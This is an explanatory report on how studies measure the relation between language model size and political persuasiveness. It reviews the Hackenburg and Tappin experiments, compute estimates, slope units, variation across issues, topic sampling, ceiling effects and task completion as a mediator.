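# How issue choice and message format change estimates of persuasion scaling in language models

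## How the persuasiveness of a model is measured and related to its size

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what comes next. Such models can draft political leaflets or argue politics in a chat window, and experiments show that both can change people's stated opinions. *Persuasion scaling* is the relation between a model's size and how much it changes those opinions. Researchers study it mostly to make forecasts. If persuasiveness rises steeply with size, whoever controls the largest models has a growing advantage in swaying opinion. Other factors deserve more attention if it barely rises, such as how companies train their models after the initial stage.

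Two projects with overlapping authors have directly measured how persuasiveness relates to model size. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 models that each wrote short messages for American readers. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) ran conversations between models and British adults, with 76,977 participants across three studies. Both projects estimate how fast persuasion grows with size, but whether the estimates are as comparable as they look depends on what the experiments measured and in what units.

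### One experiment from start to finish

The first of the British studies is a good one to follow through, because it includes both conversations and fixed messages.

A participant signs up through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research, passes a short writing test and answers questions on age, education and party. Software then picks one of ten *issue stances* at random. An issue stance is the specific policy position that the model will argue for, such as that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to net zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive. The participant rates the policy on three scales from 0 to 100: how far they support it, whether it would be a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reverse the "bad idea" answer so that 100 always means full agreement with the stance.

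Participants are then randomly assigned to one of three groups. About 75% have a conversation of two to ten turns with a model instructed to persuade them of the stance without revealing that aim. Another 5% read a single message of about 200 words instead. The remaining 20% form the control group, and most of them chat with a model about a non-political topic. Each conversation uses a randomly chosen model, ranging from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-4o. Afterwards, all participants answer the same three questions again and are told what the study was about.

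The *persuasive effect* is the mean final agreement among people exposed to the persuasion minus the mean final agreement in the control group. If the persuaded group ends at 58 and the control group at 50 (invented figures), the effect is 8 percentage points (pp). That average could come from everyone moving 8 points or from only one person in ten moving, by 80 points, so it does not mean that 8% of people changed sides.

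The researchers measure persuasion by subtracting the control group's average second answer from the treatment group's, rather than subtracting each person's first answer from their second. People's answers drift between the two questions for reasons unrelated to the message, perhaps because writing down their reasons made them think, or because they clicked carelessly the first time. Random assignment spreads this drift evenly over both groups, so subtracting the control average removes it. The researchers use the first answer only to reduce noise in the estimate.

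The American experiment had a similar design, but Hackenburg and colleagues asked for opinions only once, after the message, with four questions instead of three, and their control group read nothing.

### Two measures of size

A model's *parameters* are the adjustable numbers inside it that training sets. The open models in the American experiment range from 70 million to 72 billion of them. Parameter counts are easy to look up when a developer publishes them, but they leave out how much text the model learned from. *Effective compute* takes in both. It is the total number of arithmetic operations that went into pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict general text. Nobody counts these operations one by one. The usual shortcut, which *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calls the standard approximation, is

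compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or a piece of one. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a paper on methods for studying scaling, explains the 6. Each token costs about 2 operations per parameter as text passes forward through the model to yield a prediction. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, at about twice that cost, and 2 + 4 = 6.

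Qwen1.5-0.5B, the smallest model in the British studies, has 0.5 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (0.5 × 10^9) × (2.4 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^21 operations, the figure that Hackenburg and colleagues list. Their other entries with known inputs also match the formula, except the one for Qwen1.5-110B-chat. Its 110 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens should give 2.64 × 10^24 operations, but the table lists 1.98 × 10^24, which corresponds to 3 trillion tokens. The difference is about an eighth of a tenfold step on a logarithmic axis, so it hardly affects the slope.

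Under the formula, a fixed compute budget can train a large model on fewer tokens or a small one on more, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out. Parameter count and compute can therefore rank models differently. Llama3-8B has a quarter of the parameters of Qwen1.5-32B, but it was trained on 15 trillion tokens while the larger model was trained on 4 trillion, so their compute is nearly equal (7.2 and 7.7 × 10^23). The mismatch is larger for newer small models. By *UberWeb*'s figures, Qwen3-1.7B was trained on 36 trillion tokens and took more compute than Qwen1.5-14B, which has eight times as many parameters.

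Developers usually keep both inputs secret for the leading commercial models. In the American experiment, the researchers assumed that GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus had 300 billion parameters, a deliberately low figure, since unconfirmed reports put them at around 1.7 trillion. For the British studies, they mostly used compute estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. For GPT-4.5, they multiplied Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 by ten, based on remarks by industry insiders. These models are at the far right of the graph, where an error in a point's position can change the slope of a fitted line the most.

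### The slope and its units

The habit of plotting performance against size owes much to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which found that a model's prediction error shrinks by a steady proportion as the model grows. Doubling the parameters multiplies the error by about 0.95. The persuasion researchers' main analyses fit something slightly different, a steady number of *points* for each multiplication of size:

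persuasive effect = a + b × ln(size)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, a sets the height of the line, and b is the *persuasion scaling slope*. In the American experiment, the researchers subtract the sample average from the logarithm, so a is the effect of a model of average size.

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so multiplying a model's size by k adds b × ln(k) to the effect, whatever the starting size. Going from 1 to 10 billion parameters adds as many points as going from 10 to 100 billion, although the second step takes ten times as many extra parameters. A straight line on a logarithmic axis therefore becomes a flattening curve on an ordinary one, which is why the "diminishing returns" in the title of the American paper are compatible with a clearly positive slope.

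The value of b depends on the unit. One natural-log unit means multiplying size by about 2.718, which is not how anyone thinks about models. Since ln(2) is 0.693 and ln(10) is 2.303, a slope per natural-log unit becomes a slope per doubling when multiplied by 0.693, and a slope per tenfold increase when multiplied by 2.303. The American experiment gave 1.26 pp per natural-log unit of parameters. The British studies, pooling all their models, gave 1.59 pp per tenfold increase in compute. In common steps:

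| Size multiplied by | American messages (size = parameters) | British conversations (size = compute) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 pp | 0.48 pp |
| 2.718 | 1.26 pp | 0.69 pp |
| 10 | 2.90 pp | 1.59 pp |

The message slope in the bottom row is almost twice the conversation slope, but the two are not directly comparable because the first is per tenfold increase in parameters and the second is per tenfold increase in compute. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) found that developers with more compute should raise parameters and tokens in equal proportion. Under that rule, ten times the parameters goes with ten times the tokens and a hundred times the compute, so 2.90 pp per tenfold parameters becomes 1.45 pp per tenfold compute. In the Qwen1.5 family, however, parameters rise 144-fold and compute 180-fold between the 0.5-billion and 72-billion models, so the same slope would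 be about 2.8 pp per tenfold compute.

So the American slope is below the British one under one assumption and well above it under the other. Slopes can be converted exactly between logarithm bases, but converting them between parameters and compute depends on which models are in the sample.

### A change in level and a change in slope

Many findings about AI persuasion concern averages. For example, conversations persuade people more than messages do, and people change their views more easily on some issues than on others. A higher average does not imply that persuasion also grows faster with model size.

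Suppose a large model is ten times the size of a small one, and researchers measure how persuasive each is in a 200-word message and in conversation. The table shows one result for messages and three possible results for conversations. All the figures are invented.

| Format | Small model | Large model | Average | Slope per tenfold size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 5 pp | 7 pp | 6 pp | 2 pp |
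| Conversation, if both models gain equally | 8 pp | 10 pp | 9 pp | 2 pp |
| Conversation, if the large model gains more | 6 pp | 12 pp | 9 pp | 6 pp |
| Conversation, if the small model gains more | 9 pp | 9 pp | 9 pp | 0 pp |

In all three versions, conversation adds an average of 3 percentage points to persuasion. When both models gain equally, the slope of persuasion against model size stays the same. When the larger model gains more, the slope triples. When the smaller model gets most of the gain, the slope falls to zero. The average gain alone is therefore not enough to determine how conversation changes the slope.

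Statisticians call the shift in level a main effect and the shift in slope an interaction. To estimate the interaction, researchers need at least two sizes of model in each format. All the fixed messages in the first British study came from GPT-4o, so the study can show how much conversation adds for that model, but not how the slope for messages differs from the slope for conversations.

Researchers subtract the same control group average from every model's average, so an error in the control average shifts all the estimates equally and doesn't change the slope of persuasiveness against model size. If the control average came out 1 point too low by chance, every model would look 1 pp more persuasive.

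Hackenburg and colleagues use similar reasoning to defend their American sample, which leaned liberal, Democratic and female. They argue that if such people are unusually easy to persuade, the most likely result is that every effect is uniformly too high, which need not change the shape of the relation with size. This argument works if receptive people add the same number of points to every model's effect, but it is weaker if they multiply every effect by the same factor. If they move twice as far for every model, effects of 5 and 7 pp become 10 and 14 pp, and the slope doubles from 2 to 4 pp.

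Whether persuasion scales faster on some issues than on others depends partly on how scaling is defined. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the American experiment, gives a hypothetical case in which doubling model size adds 1 percentage point (pp) on issues where messages work well and 0.5 pp on issues where they work badly. The first slope is twice the second in percentage points, but the two may be about the same relative to the average effect on each issue. Percentage points are better for predicting how far opinion will move, and proportions are better for judging whether large models have a special advantage on an issue.

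### Moderators that a study cannot see

A *moderator* is any feature of a study or its participants that changes how large an effect or a slope is. Format can go into the equation as a variable F, with F = 0 for a message and F = 1 for a conversation:

persuasive effect = a + b × ln(size) + c × F + d × F × ln(size)

With size centred as before, c is what conversation adds for a model of average size, and d is what it adds to the slope. Suppose researchers run only conversations, so that F is 1 for every participant. The slope they estimate is b + d, and their data cannot separate b from d. Their estimate may be right for conversations but badly wrong for messages. Recruiting more participants narrows the margin of error around the sum, but b and d still cannot be separated. Format is then a *hidden moderator*, a variable whose influence on the result does not show because the study holds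 it fixed.

In the American experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave all 22 open models the same additional training in following instructions, because otherwise the larger models might also have been better trained. They also asked every model for about 200 words, so that an effect of size would not be confused with an effect of length. As a result, the experiment could not measure any advantage large models have in longer texts. The researchers think it plausible that larger models have persuasive abilities that a 200-word text could not bring out, and they call for research on how dialogue and personalization (giving the model information about the reader so that it can tailor its case) change the relation between size and persuasiveness.

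The slope relating persuasiveness to model size can depend on the issues chosen, and the American experiment measured this only in part. The researchers could compare slopes across ten stances, but they had picked stances on which earlier work showed people could be moved, and on which the average Democrat and the average Republican both held fairly moderate views. This left room for opinions to shift, since a participant who already stands at 98 out of 100 can rise by only 2 points whatever the model writes. It also excluded issues on which either party's voters lean heavily to one side, where the slope could be steeper or shallower.

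## What statistical theory says about the choice of issues

Researchers can test the general claim that larger models are more persuasive only on particular issues. Political scientists have worked out how this affects estimates of an average effect, and the same reasoning applies to the persuasion scaling slope. In the American message experiment, the slope varied more from issue to issue, relative to its size, than the average effect did.

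### One topic and the average over topics

Clifford and Rainey (2025), in *The Limits (and Strengths) of Single-Topic Experiments*, use *topic* for any detail that researchers must fix before running an experiment. A topic is often a policy, but it can also be, for example, the amount of detail in an imaginary scenario. Each topic has its own treatment effect, and the *typical* effect is the average across all the topics the researchers might have used. A study on one topic estimates the effect for that topic, but the general claims drawn from it are usually about the typical effect.

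The usual margin of error ignores this difference. Suppose researchers split N people evenly between a treatment group and a control group, and individual answers have a standard deviation of σ_y. (A standard deviation, or SD, is roughly the typical distance from the average.) The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in an estimate, is then 2σ_y/√N. It covers only the luck of who landed in which group. If effects also vary across topics, with an SD of σ_ψ, the standard error for the typical effect is

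√(4σ_y²/N + σ_ψ²)

Recruiting more people shrinks the first term and leaves the second alone.

Clifford and Rainey take realistic values from an experiment on party cues, in which people learn which party favours a policy before giving their own view of it. On a seven-point scale, σ_y was 1.87 and σ_ψ was 0.18. With 1,000 participants, the usual standard error is 0.12 and the full one is 0.22, so the 95% confidence interval from a single-topic study is only about 55% as wide as it should be. It contains the typical effect 72% of the time instead of 95%. With 3,000 participants, this coverage falls to 51%, because the interval narrows around the effect for one topic, which is rarely the same as the typical effect.

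Psychologists have the same problem with the words and pictures they show participants. If an analysis ignores that the researchers could have picked different ones, its false positive rate rises with the number of participants and can approach 100%, according to *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019).

### Topic sampling

As a remedy, Clifford, Leeper and Rainey (2024), in *Generalizing survey experiments using topic sampling*, propose sampling topics the way pollsters sample people. Researchers define a population of topics, draw a random sample from it, run the same experiment on every sampled topic in parallel, and combine the results. For their own experiment on party cues, they drew 48 policy questions from those asked in a year of American opinion polls. The effect of the cue varied considerably across policies, and some of that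 variation was predictable.

*Estimators for Topic-Sampling Designs* (Clifford and Rainey, 2023) describes two ways to combine results across topics. The first makes no assumption about how effects are spread across topics, and gives the right typical effect on average as long as the sampling was done properly. The second is a hierarchical model, which assumes that the effects for different topics follow a bell curve and estimates the centre and width of that curve along with the effect for each topic. For a topic with few participants, the model also draws on data from the other topics, so if the topic's own data suggest an implausibly large effect, the model pulls the estimate back toward the average. The width of the curve shows how much the choice of topic matters.

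The precision of the average depends heavily on how much the effect varies across topics. *Topic Sampling @ SPSA 2024*, a set of conference slides by Rainey and Clifford (2024), tests its method on several populations of topics with the same typical effect, 0.36. When the effect was identical on every topic, the 90% interval for the typical effect ran from 0.33 to 0.42. When topics had one of two very different effects, it ran from 0.04 to 0.57. The slides recommend about 25 to 50 topics and 20% to 50% more participants in total. The increase is modest because researchers don't need a precise estimate for each topic.

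Hackenburg and colleagues chose their ten issues by criteria rather than at random, but their analysis treats the issues as a sample from a larger set. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* defends this practice on the grounds that the researchers only need to have been able to choose other items, even if they did not draw the items at random. That is a good reason to include differences between issues in the margin of error. But it makes the larger set something like "issues of the kind these researchers would pick", which is vaguer than a list of poll questions.

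### Giving each issue its own slope

The step from effects to slopes is short. The earlier equation gave every issue the same level a and the same slope b. Now each issue j gets its own departure from both:

effect = (a + u_j) + (b + v_j) × x + m + w + e

The table explains the terms, with the values that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated from 720 messages.

| Term | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
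| x | natural logarithm of the parameter count, shifted so that a model of average size has x = 0 | known for each open model |
| a | mean effect of an average-sized model, over issues | 5.77 pp |
| u_j | how much more persuadable issue j is than the mean issue | SD 2.32 pp |
| b | mean slope over issues | 1.26 pp per natural-log unit |
| v_j | how much steeper the slope is on issue j than the mean slope | SD 0.87 |
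| m | how much better or worse a particular model does than its size suggests | SD 0.98 pp |
| w | the same for a particular message | SD 3.42 pp |
| e | error from the limited number of participants | varies |

The estimated correlation between u_j and v_j is 0.35, with a 95% interval from −0.43 to 0.86. A correlation of 1 would mean that the slope increased perfectly linearly with persuadability across issues, and 0 would mean that the two had no linear relation.

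Many researchers include a term like u_j but leave out v_j, which lets groups differ in level but forces one slope on all of them. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* advises against this. Leaving out v_j makes results look more certain than they are. *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models* reports simulations of a related design in which leaving out the crucial slope term produced false positives 10% of the time with 4 repetitions per condition and 24% with 16, compared with an intended rate of 5%. Analyses that included the term stayed close to 5%. The persuasion researchers did include v_j, so we can ask how much their slope depends on their issues.

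### What the published values imply

Hackenburg and colleagues published the values in the table. The calculations in the rest of this section are original to this report and are based on the assumption that slopes follow a bell curve across issues.

If issue slopes follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie within 1.96 SDs of the mean, or between −0.45 and 2.97 pp per natural-log unit (1.26 ± 1.96 × 0.87). On those issues, a tenfold increase in parameters would produce anything from a loss of 1.0 pp to a gain of 6.8 pp, around a mean gain of 2.9 pp. The slope would be negative on about 7% of issues, meaning that larger models would persuade people less.

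The range of likely slopes for a single new issue is much wider than the published 95% interval for the mean slope, 0.65 to 1.87, because that interval is about the average over issues. Someone who wants to predict how larger models will affect opinion on one new issue needs the wider range. Even that range is uncertain, because the SD of slopes across issues, estimated at 0.87, has an interval from 0.52 to 1.56. With an SD of 0.52, fewer than 1% of issues would have negative slopes, and with an SD of 1.56, about 21% would.

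The SD also shows how much error comes from the choice of issues alone. With k issues drawn at random, it is 0.87/√k:

| Number of issues | Standard error per natural-log unit | Standard error per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 pp | 2.00 pp |
| 2 | 0.62 pp | 1.42 pp |
| 10 | 0.28 pp | 0.63 pp |
| 50 | 0.12 pp | 0.28 pp |

A study with one issue could measure that issue's slope perfectly and still misestimate the mean slope by 0.87, which is over two thirds of the mean slope. With ten issues, variation between issues causes less error but is still the main source of it. The published interval implies a total standard error of about 0.31, which would fall only to 0.28 if every other source of error were removed. So the 25,982 participants were probably more than enough to estimate the mean slope, and a repeat of the experiment would gain more from extra issues than from extra people.

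The choice of issues also complicates comparisons between formats. Suppose one team measured the slope for messages on ten issues and another measured it for conversations on ten different issues. Even if format made no difference and both teams had unlimited participants, the difference between their slopes would have a standard error of 0.39 pp per natural-log unit, or 0.90 pp per tenfold increase. A gap of 1 pp per tenfold increase would therefore be weak evidence that format matters. Testing both formats on the same issues removes most of this error, because anything that makes an issue's slope steep or shallow in both formats cancels out.

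### Absolute and proportional slopes

Some of the variation in slopes might just reflect variation in average effects. In the preprint of the American experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues noted that model size added little on affirmative action, where the average effect was small, and more on veterans' healthcare, where it was much larger. They left open whether the slopes are proportional to the average effects, but the published values allow a rough test.

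In the strict version of the idea, the slope is the same fraction of the average effect on every issue. That fraction would have to be 1.26/5.77, or about 0.22, so a tenfold increase in parameters would add about half of the average effect on any issue. The SD of slopes would then be 0.51, which is 0.22 times the SD of average effects, and the correlation between slopes and average effects would be exactly 1.

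| | SD of slopes | Correlation with average effect | Extra slope on an issue 1 SD more persuadable than average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same slope on every issue | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Strictly proportional slopes | 0.51 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Estimates | 0.87 (0.52 to 1.56) | 0.35 (−0.43 to 0.86) | 0.30 (−0.37 to 0.75) |

The last column is the correlation multiplied by the SD of slopes. An issue that is 1 SD more persuadable than average, with an average effect of about 8.1 pp, would have an expected slope of 1.56 instead of 1.26. The bracketed range in that column reflects only the uncertainty in the correlation, so it is, if anything, too narrow.

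Strict proportionality doesn't fit well, because the slopes seem to vary too much and too little of their variation is associated with the average effects. I would treat this conclusion cautiously, though, because the proportional figure of 0.51 is itself uncertain. The SD of average effects could be anywhere from 1.21 to 4.41, which would put that figure between 0.26 and 0.96.

A looser version is easier to reconcile with the data, in which slopes might generally be proportional to average effects but also vary between issues for reasons unrelated to persuadability. An issue 1 SD more persuadable would then have an extra slope of 0.51, well inside the range from −0.37 to 0.75. But that range also includes zero, so the data are equally compatible with slopes unrelated to average effects.

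Ten issues are too few to estimate the correlation between the slope and the average effect precisely. Even if researchers knew both values exactly for each issue and found a correlation of 0.35, the standard formula would give a 95% interval from about −0.36 to 0.80, almost as wide as the published one. With 50 issues and the same correlation, the interval would run from 0.08 to 0.57, which excludes both zero and perfect proportionality.

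Whether the scaling slope differs between issues depends partly on the units. Two factors can interact on one scale but have additive effects on another, as *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* explains for judgements of truth. For example, if each issue's slope is strictly proportional to the average effect on that issue, dividing the slopes by those averages makes them equal.

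*Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a genetics paper, gives the example of a gene that raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another. Because the effect reverses direction, the interaction remains on any scale. The equivalent here would be an issue on which messages persuade people but larger models write less persuasive ones. Under strict proportionality, slopes are negative only where the average effect is negative, which is about 0.6% of issues according to the published values. The estimated spread of slopes implies that about 7% of slopes are negative. A few well-measured issues with positive effects and clearly negative slopes would rule out proportionality more convincingly than a better estimate of the correlation.

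### How the ends of the scale compress a slope

The limited room near the top of the scale could by itself make slopes proportional. Suppose a small model moves everyone 10% of the remaining distance to 100, and a model ten times larger moves them 14%. (These figures are invented.) The effect is then the share multiplied by the room left:

| Agreement without persuasion | Room left | Small model | Large model | Slope per tenfold size |
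|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 8.0 pp | 11.2 pp | 3.2 pp |
| 50 | 50 | 5.0 pp | 7.0 pp | 2.0 pp |
| 80 | 20 | 2.0 pp | 2.8 pp | 0.8 pp |
| 95 | 5 | 0.5 pp | 0.7 pp | 0.2 pp |

The large model is 40% more persuasive in every row, but the slope in percentage points is sixteen times steeper in the top row than in the bottom row. A study of an issue with 95% average agreement would probably find no slope, because few experiments can detect a difference of 0.2 percentage points.

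When the outcome is a yes or no, such as a vote, economists can use the *persuasion rate* to account for how many people are left to persuade. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018) formally defines it as the share of people who take an action because of a message, among those who would not have taken it otherwise. If support rises from 60% to 64%, the message has persuaded 4 of the 40 people in every hundred who were not already supporters, a rate of 10%. A rise from 90% to 91% is also a rate of 10%. Both figures assume that the message drives nobody away. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) points out that a small average effect can mean either that few people were left to persuade or that the message persuaded few of those who were. For attitudes measured on a 0–100 scale, dividing the change by the distance left to 100 makes a similar correction,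 but only if people move a fixed share of that distance.

People might instead move a fixed number of points until they hit the top of the scale, in which case average agreement is a poor guide to how much room they have to move. Suppose the small model moves people 5 points and the large one moves them 10. If everyone starts at 69, the slope is 5 pp per tenfold increase. If half start at 98 and half at 40, the average is still 69, but those at 98 rise by only 2 points whichever model they read. The mean effects are then 3.5 and 6 pp, and the slope is 2.5 pp.

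The bottom of the scale can distort results differently, by hiding much of the average effect while leaving the slope unchanged. Someone who answers 0 may be so opposed that they would have answered −10 on a longer scale. If the small model moves this person 10 points and the large model moves them 20, their recorded answers are 0 and 10. The slope is still 10 points, but the average effect of the two models is measured as 5 points instead of 15. If the person had started at −15, the recorded answers would be 0 and 5, and the slope would shrink as well.

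When an experiment finds no effect, it is hard to prove that a ceiling hid it. *Robustness of statistical methods* describes a dispute over an experiment in which thinking about cleanliness made people judge moral transgressions less harshly. A replication found no difference. One side argued that the ratings in the replication were so close to the maximum that no difference could show. Others analyzed the same data and concluded that the ceiling could not explain the failure to replicate.

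A rough calculation for the American experiment tests whether limited room to move explains the variation in slopes. If people moved a fixed share of the remaining distance to full agreement, and issues differed only in that distance, its SD would be the same percentage of its mean as the SD of slopes is of theirs, which is 69%. With an average distance of 50 points, the SD would have to be about 35 points. If average agreement on all ten issues lay between 30 and 70, however, the SD could be at most about 20 points. Limited room could therefore explain some of the variation in slopes, but probably not most of it, unless the true SD of slopes is near the bottom of its interval.

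### What choosing moderate issues leaves behind

Choosing issues with moderate party averages makes differences between models easier to detect and keeps the slope from shrinking merely because participants have little room to move on the scale. This protection is incomplete, because Democrats could average 69 on an issue even if half of them were at 98. A stricter rule would be based on how many participants start near either end of the scale.

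Choosing issues on which messages had already moved opinion may bias the slope. Clifford and Rainey consider a similar case for average effects, in which researchers deliberately pick a topic 1 SD more responsive than the mean. With their party-cue values and 1,000 participants, the 95% interval contains the typical effect 67% of the time, and nearly all the intervals that miss it are too high. Adding more topics chosen this way would not remove the bias, because they would all be off in the same direction.

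The effect of issue selection on the mean slope depends on the correlation between an issue's persuadability and its slope, which ten issues measure poorly. Suppose the ten issues are on average 1 SD more persuadable than policy issues in general. With a correlation of 0.35, the mean slope over all issues would be about 0.96 pp per natural-log unit instead of the published 1.26. With strictly proportional slopes, it would be about 0.75. Per tenfold increase, the published 2.9 pp would fall to 2.2 or 1.7 pp. If the correlation is negative, the mean slope over all issues would be steeper than the published one. Slopes may also vary more across all issues than across these ten, since the selection removed the issues most unlike the rest.

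Clifford and Rainey still see a use for hand-picked topics early in a line of research. Researchers can use these topics to show, with few resources, that an effect exists, and it is often reasonable to assume that the effect has the same direction on other topics. That assumption is safer for average effects than for slopes, because many more issues could plausibly have a negative slope than a negative effect.

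On the excluded issues, one party's voters are nearly unanimous, so they can move only slightly toward their party's position but could in principle move far away from it. Whether they do depends on how firmly they hold their views, which is a question for experiments on prior attitudes. A random draw from a list of poll questions would include these issues, and the slope would then reflect this ceiling on agreement. That slope is the right one for some forecasts, because a campaign can't gain votes from people who were already certain to support it, however large its model.

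## Single-message experiments across models of different sizes

Hackenburg and colleagues ran their American message experiment between 9 April and 17 May 2024. The strongest models they tested, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were then among the best available to the public. Newer models have long since replaced both, so the results are out of date as a ranking of models. The relation the researchers found between model size and persuasiveness is still worth examining in detail, because it depends heavily on the limitations of the smallest models tested.

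### How the experiment worked

The 22 open models came from five families: Pythia, Qwen1.5, Llama 2, Yi and Falcon. A family is a set of models that one developer releases in several sizes, mostly with similar designs and training text, so comparing models within a family isolates the effect of size better than comparing models from different families. The researchers started with base models, which have only been pre-trained and don't reliably follow instructions, and trained each one on the same 10,000 examples of instructions paired with good answers.

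A pilot with 2,325 participants tested whether the choice of training examples affected persuasiveness. It compared three versions of Llama-2-7B, each trained on a different set of examples, with Meta's own instruction-following version. The four versions did not differ significantly in persuasiveness, which is reassuring, but the pilot covered only one model size. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus also came with their developers' own post-training, so the models at the top of the range differ from the smaller ones in both size and post-training.

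Each model wrote 30 messages, three on each issue. The three prompts differed slightly in wording, but each was a plain request for a persuasive text.

About 75% of the participants, all adult US citizens, read a message from a model, 5% read a human-written one, and 20% formed the control group. The researchers split the first group evenly over four size classes and then evenly over the models in each class. Small models therefore had far fewer readers each, as the approximate numbers implied by these proportions show:

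| Size class | Models | Readers per model | Readers per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 to 7 billion parameters | 14 | 350 | 12 |
| 9 to 40 billion | 6 | 810 | 27 |
| 69 to 72 billion | 2 | 2,440 | 81 |
| GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus | 2 | 2,440 | 81 |

### The slope and the shape of the curve

The average effect is 5.77 percentage points (95% interval 4.07 to 7.48), and the slope is 2.9 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters (95% interval 1.5 to 4.3).

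Hackenburg and colleagues say the 5.77 pp estimate applies to a model of average size, which they give as 37.9 billion parameters. That figure is the ordinary mean of the 24 sizes, and the two closed models, assumed to have 300 billion parameters each, raise it considerably. But the researchers centred the logarithm of size, and if they did so in the usual way, the average model has only about 6 billion parameters. The fitted line then rises from about zero for the 70-million-parameter model to about 10.7 pp at 300 billion. If the 5.77 pp applied at 37.9 billion instead, the line would start at −2.2 pp, which would imply that the smallest model moved readers away from the stance it argued for.

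The slope persisted when the researchers allowed for differences between model families and when they dropped Pythia-70M, the smallest model. Its messages were often incoherent, and participants were much more likely to identify them as AI-written. Results were similar when the researchers assumed that the closed models had a trillion parameters or more. The number of parameters predicted persuasiveness far better than the number of pre-training tokens alone.

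Whether the relation is really a straight line on a logarithmic axis is harder to settle. Adding squared and cubed terms, which would let the line bend, did not significantly improve the fit. The researchers then tried several other curves, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They compared the curves on AIC and BIC, two scores that reward a close fit and penalize extra parameters, BIC more heavily. They also left out one model at a time and measured how well each curve predicted it from the others. Lower is better in every column, and the AIC and BIC columns give the distance from the best curve:

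| Curve | AIC | BIC | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | 0 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Logistic | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.39 |
| Log-linear (the straight line) | 9.4 | 1.5 | 1.47 |
| Power law | 11.3 | 3.5 | 1.51 |
| Saturating growth | 95.4 | 87.6 | 3.17 |

The log-logistic curve levels off towards a maximum even on a logarithmic axis. It beats the straight line clearly on AIC but only barely on BIC, and the top four curves have similar prediction errors.

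These four curves give similar estimates within the range of the data but very different forecasts for larger models. The log-logistic curve implies that, compared with a model with 300 billion parameters, one with 3 trillion would be less than 1 pp more persuasive and one with 30 trillion about 1.25 pp more. Extending the straight line gives 2.9 and 5.8 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a power law would imply gains of perhaps 5 pp, and that a gap between 1 and 5 pp can decide elections. Their expectation that size will soon stop mattering for single messages therefore depends largely on a curve that fits only modestly better than the others.

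The case for levelling off is stronger if the closed models had 1.7 trillion parameters each, as rumoured, because they would then be nearly six times the assumed size but no more persuasive. Under that assumption, the AIC gap between the curves that level off and the others grows to between 15 and 25.

### Small models that matched the largest

Qwen1.5-7B and Llama-2-13B performed similarly to the two closed models, and neither closed model was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B. No model's messages were significantly more persuasive than the human-written ones. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that a persuasive model is cheaper and easier to obtain than many had assumed, since 10,000 freely available training examples and a mid-sized open model are enough.

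The published slope doesn't fit this result well. On the straight-line fit, going from 7 to 300 billion parameters adds 4.7 pp, which is most of the average effect, and even the low end of the slope's interval would add 2.4 pp. The description of the largest models as "only slightly more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size or less fits the direct comparisons and the log-logistic curve much better than it fits the published slope.

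Part of the explanation may be that the direct comparisons are imprecise. The paper's fit statistics imply that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 30 points. With about 350 readers for Qwen1.5-7B and 2,440 for Claude 3 Opus, the difference between them has a margin of error of roughly 3 to 4 pp. A significance test would miss a true gap of 3 pp about half the time. The comparison therefore makes a very large gap unlikely, but it can't show that the two models were equally persuasive.

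The other explanation is that persuasiveness really does rise steeply with model size among small models and more gradually among large ones. The researchers' analysis of the messages offers some support for this.

### Task completion

To find out why larger models were more persuasive, the researchers measured several features of each message: its length, the variety of its vocabulary, how easy it was to read, and how much moral and emotional language it contained. They also gave each message one point for each of three basic requirements:

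- It is legible, with mostly correct spelling, punctuation and grammar.
- It is mostly about the assigned issue.
- It mostly argues for the assigned side.

The total, from 0 to 3, is the *task completion* score. Two of the researchers independently rated 200 messages on the three criteria and agreed on 581 of the 600 judgements. A third settled the rest. GPT-4's ratings matched the human ratings 96% of the time, so the researchers used it to score all the messages. The match was lowest, at 91.5%, on whether a message argued for the side it was meant to support.

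Of these features, only task completion significantly predicted how persuasive a model was. Models with an average task completion score of 2 or less were not persuasive, and persuasiveness rose steeply between scores of 2.5 and 3. Larger models scored higher, and GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus had perfect scores.

Differences in how often models argue for the right side could produce such a steep rise. Suppose every model always writes legibly and on topic, and each message moves readers 8 points towards the side it argues for (an invented figure). A model that always argues for the right side scores 3 and has an effect of 8 pp. One that does so three quarters of the time scores 2.75 and has an effect of only 4 pp. One that picks a side at random scores 2.5 and has no effect on average, although each of its messages is as persuasive as the best model's.

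The researchers then added the task completion score to their main regression, so that the slope for model size compared larger and smaller models with the same score. If larger models persuade more people only because they more reliably write a usable message, this slope should be close to zero. It did shrink towards zero and was no longer statistically significant, while task completion still predicted persuasiveness. This is what one would expect if task completion is a *mediator*, a step through which size affects persuasiveness.

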